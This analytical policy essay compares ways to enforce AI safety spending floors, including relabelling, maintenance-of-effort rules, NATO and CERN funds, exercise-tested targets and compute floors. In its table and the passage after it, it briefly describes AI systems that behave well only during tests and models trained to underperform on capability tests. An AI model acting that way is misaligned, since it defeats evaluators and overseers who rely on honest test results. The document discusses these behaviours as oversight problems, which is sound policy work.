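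NATO's definition of core defence spending works this way. NATO counts a member's spending on common infrastructure only up to its net contribution, which excludes money that comes back to the member. The definition gave NATO grounds to reject most of what Czechia had added to its total. The resilience guideline has no such list.

A ministry can still change its projects to make them qualify. A research council that funds work on reliable software could add a test for deception to each project and count the whole grant, unless a checker reads the grant and allows only the cost of the test. If the average grant is €500,000, the €1.7 billion gap amounts to 3,400 grants a year. About 15 full-time reviewers could read them all at a day per grant, so checking public grants would cost little. The list will also shift actual spending towards whatever is on it, as Britain's aid rules did with hotels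 for refugees, and it will go out of date as safety techniques become commercial products.

Research inside companies is harder to check. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR describes gathering information for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR's questions had to have an obvious link to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them at will. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Anyone enforcing a floor would need a legal right to see the companies' records directly.

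### Maintenance of effort

A maintenance-of-effort rule requires a government to keep up what it already spends, so only increases can fill the gap. The €1.6 billion that the ministry would otherwise relabel was also in last year's budget, so it no longer counts. But budgets can grow even without a floor. Suppose the programmes that a ministry could plausibly count, such as cyber defence and grid repair, cost €10 billion and would have grown by 5% anyway. That growth fills €0.5 billion of the gap, so the floor requires only €1.2 billion in additional spending.

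This advantage can disappear quickly. If the baseline stays at €10 billion while the programmes and GDP both grow by 5% a year, planned growth fills the whole gap by the fourth year. A baseline that rises with GDP avoids this problem.

Governments can also manipulate the baseline. A government that cuts these programmes by €1 billion in the baseline year and then reverses the cut can report €1 billion of new money. Using a three-year average as the baseline reduces that to a third of a billion. A government that expects a baseline also has a reason to delay new spending until the baseline year has passed. Choosing a year before the negotiations began removes that reason.

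Some American federal grants have for decades required states to maintain their own spending. The main law on special education forbids states to cut their spending on it from year to year, and a state that does so can lose the same amount of federal money. After South Carolina made cuts in 2009–10, the US Department of Education refused to excuse about $36 million of them and moved to take that sum from the state's grant. The welfare reform of 1996 is looser. It requires states to spend at least 75–80% of what they spent on poor families in 1994, an amount Congress has never raised for inflation. Many states have met this requirement by counting preschool programmes, college grants or even the spending of private charities.

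### Paying into a common fund

If a country has to pay its €2 billion into an international fund, its ministries can't meet the floor by relabelling existing spending. The most it can do to offset the payment is close its own €0.3 billion programme, which still leaves €1.7 billion of new money. But it gives up control over what the money buys, and its voters see less for it. In the model, a billion spent at home had a net political cost of 0.8, because it paid for some things that voters like. For a billion sent to the fund, the net political cost is close to 1, so governments will be more reluctant to sign up.

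NATO has a pool of this kind, called common funding, which members pay into according to a formula based largely on national income. Full Fact's *How much does the US contribute to NATO?* puts it at about €5.3 billion for 2026. According to NATO, the civil budget is €528 million and the military budget €2.42 billion, which leaves about €2.3 billion for shared construction and communications. The pool is growing fast: SIPRI's *NATO’s direct funding arrangements* gives just under €3.8 billion for 2024, and Langford reports a ceiling of €6.5 billion for 2027. Even that ceiling is only a little over 0.01% of the members' combined GDP, so NATO's pool is a precedent for an AI safety fund of 0.01% of GDP but not for one of 0.1%.

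The formula is still subject to politics. The United States has about half of the alliance's income but pays 14.9% of the pool, the same as Germany. Its share was over 28% in 1997, and SIPRI attributes the cut from about 22% to 16% in 2021 to American pressure. In April 2026, Secretary General Rutte proposed a GDP-based share for aid to Ukraine. France and Britain objected, and UNITED24 Media reports that some members wanted the formula to count what they already contribute to a European loan. Governments can therefore relabel spending even in a common fund if they decide what counts as a payment.

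Raising the money doesn't guarantee results. NATO's *Improving the Governance Aspects of the Common Funded Capability Delivery Process* (2016) responds to an audit which found that a package of shared capabilities could take 16 years to complete. Every step needed consensus in several committees, and most packages did not originate in NATO's own defence planning. Technology projects were especially prone to delay, and attempts to speed up delivery had not visibly helped by mid-2016. An AI safety fund this slow would deliver methods for AI systems no longer in use.

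Contractors can also shape the spending. SIPRI describes a classified, NATO-funded study of missile defence that an industrial consortium completed in 2006. The American firm that led the consortium then won a €75 million contract for the work. An AI safety fund would run the same risk, because the companies that know most about advanced models would probably advise it and also want its grants.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a closer model for research. Its 25 member states are paying 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, ranging from 252 million for Germany to 2.1 million for Estonia, according to CERN. Britain's 186 million is about 0.006% of its GDP. Shares are based on net national income, a measure related to GDP. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) shows that a two-thirds majority of members could approve them, so no single country had a veto. When CERN waived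 Ukraine's payment for 2026, the members covered the shortfall in proportion to their shares, according to CERN.

Members still watch how much of their money comes back to them. CERN divides each country's share of the value of supply contracts by its share of the budget, so a country that pays 10% and whose firms win 8% scores 0.8. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* puts 18 of the 25 members below 1 for the year from March 2026. It lists nine of them, including Britain, as eligible for limited tendering, which restricts bidding to firms from selected countries. Limited tendering helps keep members paying, though the laboratory may have to pass over a cheaper bid. An AI safety fund would face stronger pressure to return money to its members, because most of the leading companies and chips are in a few countries. CERN's task is also easier in that physics results don't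 need a company to adopt them.

### Capability targets tested by exercises

Under capability targets, compliance depends on what a country can do rather than on how much it spends. Suppose an international body sets targets that would take €2 billion a year of well-spent money to meet. The existing €0.3 billion helps, and so might half of the €1.6 billion in grid and cyber spending that the ministry would otherwise have relabelled. The country would then need €0.9 billion of new money. That is less than under a closed list, but the country would have the capabilities the targets require. It would also save money by finding cheaper ways to meet them. The Atlantic Council's *Optimizing the NATO 1.5 percent investment commitment for energy security* (2026) argues for a capability-based framework of this kind for energy projects under NATO's resilience guideline.

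Bank stress tests are more credible when the results are published, banks must fix any shortfall, and the test covers the right risks. In 2009, American supervisors estimated how much 19 large banks would lose in a deep recession and published the results for each. Ten banks needed about $75 billion of extra capital between them, and they had to raise it or take it from the government. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test of its capital in July 2011, but it ran short of funding and needed a rescue that October.

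Civil emergency exercises often find weaknesses that governments then leave in place. In 2016, Britain simulated a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the report concluded that the country's plans and capacity weren't sufficient for a severe one. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The next table sets out four possible targets for resilience to AI and how an inspector might check them.

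| Target | Check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every large hospital can restore patient records and laboratory systems from offline backups within 72 hours | Choose hospitals at random and time a restoration on spare machines | An attack on every hospital at once |
| National laboratories can identify an unfamiliar virus within five days | Send in disguised, harmless samples | Whether doctors would have sent a sample at all |
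| Data centres can stop a named AI system within four hours of a government order | Run a dummy system on rented chips and give the order | Copies running abroad or on unregistered machines |
| No AI system in wide use deceives its users | Question the systems under many conditions | A system that behaves well only during tests |

An inspector could check the hospital target well. The target is also demanding, since Ireland's health service needed about four months to restore nearly all its applications after a ransomware attack in 2021. Inspectors could also check the laboratory and data-centre targets, although those tests cover only part of the danger. The target on deception sounds the most important, but no inspector could confirm it. The AI Futures Project expects companies might train models to underperform on capability tests, and thinks auditors could expose this by training the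 models further on the tested tasks. There is no comparably direct way to prove that a system will never deceive anyone.

Test results depend heavily on who chooses which hospitals to test. If 60 of a country's 100 large hospitals are ready, five chosen at random will all pass only about 7% of the time. If the health ministry chooses the five, it can pick ones that are ready, and all five will pass.

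### A floor on compute

A compute floor would apply mainly to AI companies. Suppose the companies in the model country must devote computing worth €2 billion to safety and already devote €0.3 billion. They can't count roads or salaries, so relabelling is harder than under a loose spending floor, but they have plenty of capability research to relabel. If k is 1, they relabel €0.8 billion and add €0.9 billion.

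Inspectors have good ways to see how companies use their chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes an AI Futures Project plan for a deal between the United States and China, reports that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Governments could therefore send new chips only to licensed buyers. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering customers' questions sends out mostly text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, which would stop them from joining a large training run but still let them serve customers. Another method would compare what is in a chip's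 memory with the work the company declared.

None of this shows why the work was done. Suppose a company trains a model to follow its instructions even when a user tries to talk it out of them. The company may be studying how safety training fails, or preparing its next product, or both. The program, the chips and the network traffic can be identical in either case. A perfect record proves which program ran, but whether the work is safety research depends on the question the researchers asked and what the company does with the answer.

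The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results, or letting them donate the compute to outside safety organisations. In the model, publication adds a cost to every relabelled billion, because competitors benefit from the results. If that cost is 0.5, companies relabel only until r + 0.5 = 0.8, so they relabel €0.3 billion and add €1.4 billion. They could still rerun old experiments to fill the quota, but publication would let outsiders notice. A regulator would also have to measure processing power rather than count chips, so that companies couldn't meet the floor with their oldest machines.

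Real safety work can also speed up capability research. For its forecasts, the project assumes that a 25% safety share advances capability as much as giving capability research another 5% of the compute. It therefore considers an alternative in which companies keep results private, auditors estimate how much each company would gain by using its results in its best models, and the regulator adjusts the floor accordingly. Gan's model suggests that these estimates would be useful. If a regulator fixes the shares without knowing whether safety work also advances capability, the chance of catastrophe can be 5.9 percentage points higher than if it had known. In his main case, learning this removes the worst-case loss, while learning whether safety research is unproductive leaves it unchanged.

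No government has enforced a compute floor, and the best-known voluntary one, OpenAI's 20%, lapsed without any outside check. The METR evaluator favours opening all AI research to outsiders, which would make most rules easy to verify. The evaluator concedes that this would nearly wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and a large part of America's lead over China.

Governments could start with the computers they already own. The Brussels think tank ICFG recommends redirecting public investment in computing towards AI safety research and specialised models for science. Reserving a tenth of the hours on a public supercomputer for safety research could produce entirely new work without any new money.

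### Which rules suit research and which suit resilience

A common fund directly addresses the temptation to let other countries pay for safety research, and CERN shows that governments will pay for shared research over many years. At 0.01% of GDP, contributions would fall within the range governments already accept for such bodies. A compute floor with a publication requirement suits companies better than a fund, because they hold the largest models and a public fund can't make them provide chips. Capability targets suit research poorly because nobody can schedule a discovery. Maintenance-of-effort rules, which require governments to keep up their past spending, achieve little where that spending is close to zero.

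Maintenance-of-effort rules help most with resilience, where ministries have large existing budgets to relabel. Inspectors can also test what resilience spending produces, such as a hospital's backups, so exercises should do more to prevent gaming than a longer list of eligible projects. A common fund makes sense only for the parts of resilience that cross borders, such as laboratories that detect outbreaks early, because most countries would reasonably refuse to let an international committee decide which of their substations to repair.

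### The case against any floor

The oldest objection to a floor is that it limits a government's freedom to change its budget. If public spending is 40% of GDP, a floor of 0.1% of GDP takes up 0.25% of the budget, an amount few finance ministers would notice after a year or two. The average share in Jones's simulations, 8.1% of GDP, would take up a fifth. Rigidity is therefore a weak argument against a small floor but a very strong one against a large floor. Letting governments meet a small floor on average over several years would also keep a recession from forcing sudden cuts elsewhere.

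Waste is a more serious problem because the field has few people. The usual answer is to raise the floor gradually, but this conflicts with the ministry model. If the floor for the example country starts at €0.3 billion and rises by 25% a year, it takes nine years to pass €2 billion. The ministry can relabel €0.4 billion of existing spending even under a strict list, so the floor brings in no new money until the fourth year. A common fund could avoid this by collecting money early and spending it as good proposals arrive, provided that someone watches for idle balances like those that built up in Philippine disaster funds.

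A floor can also lead those already spending more to cut back, as it did with India's most generous companies. Setting a floor for governments above what any country now spends avoids most of this danger. But a low compute floor could give a company with an ambitious safety team an excuse to shrink that team.

The AI Futures Project itself raises a deeper objection to any fixed share of compute. A constant share slows AI development mostly at low levels of capability, when delay is least valuable. It also gives companies no credit for choosing safer but more expensive designs. In principle, the project prefers a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company poses, and the government would require that estimate to stay below, for example, 1% a month. But companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use a risk estimate to punish a company it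 disliked. A fixed share protects companies from that kind of abuse because it applies to all frontier companies.

Critics of NATO's percentages often recommend capability targets as a less political alternative, but these are open to politics too, because governments that expect to fail an exercise will argue for an easier one and try to keep the results secret. A scenario that suits everyone may also leave out the most likely attack. Still, an exercise produces a result that is hard to dispute, such as whether a hospital got its records back within 72 hours, whereas officials can argue for years about whether a passenger railway counts as defence.
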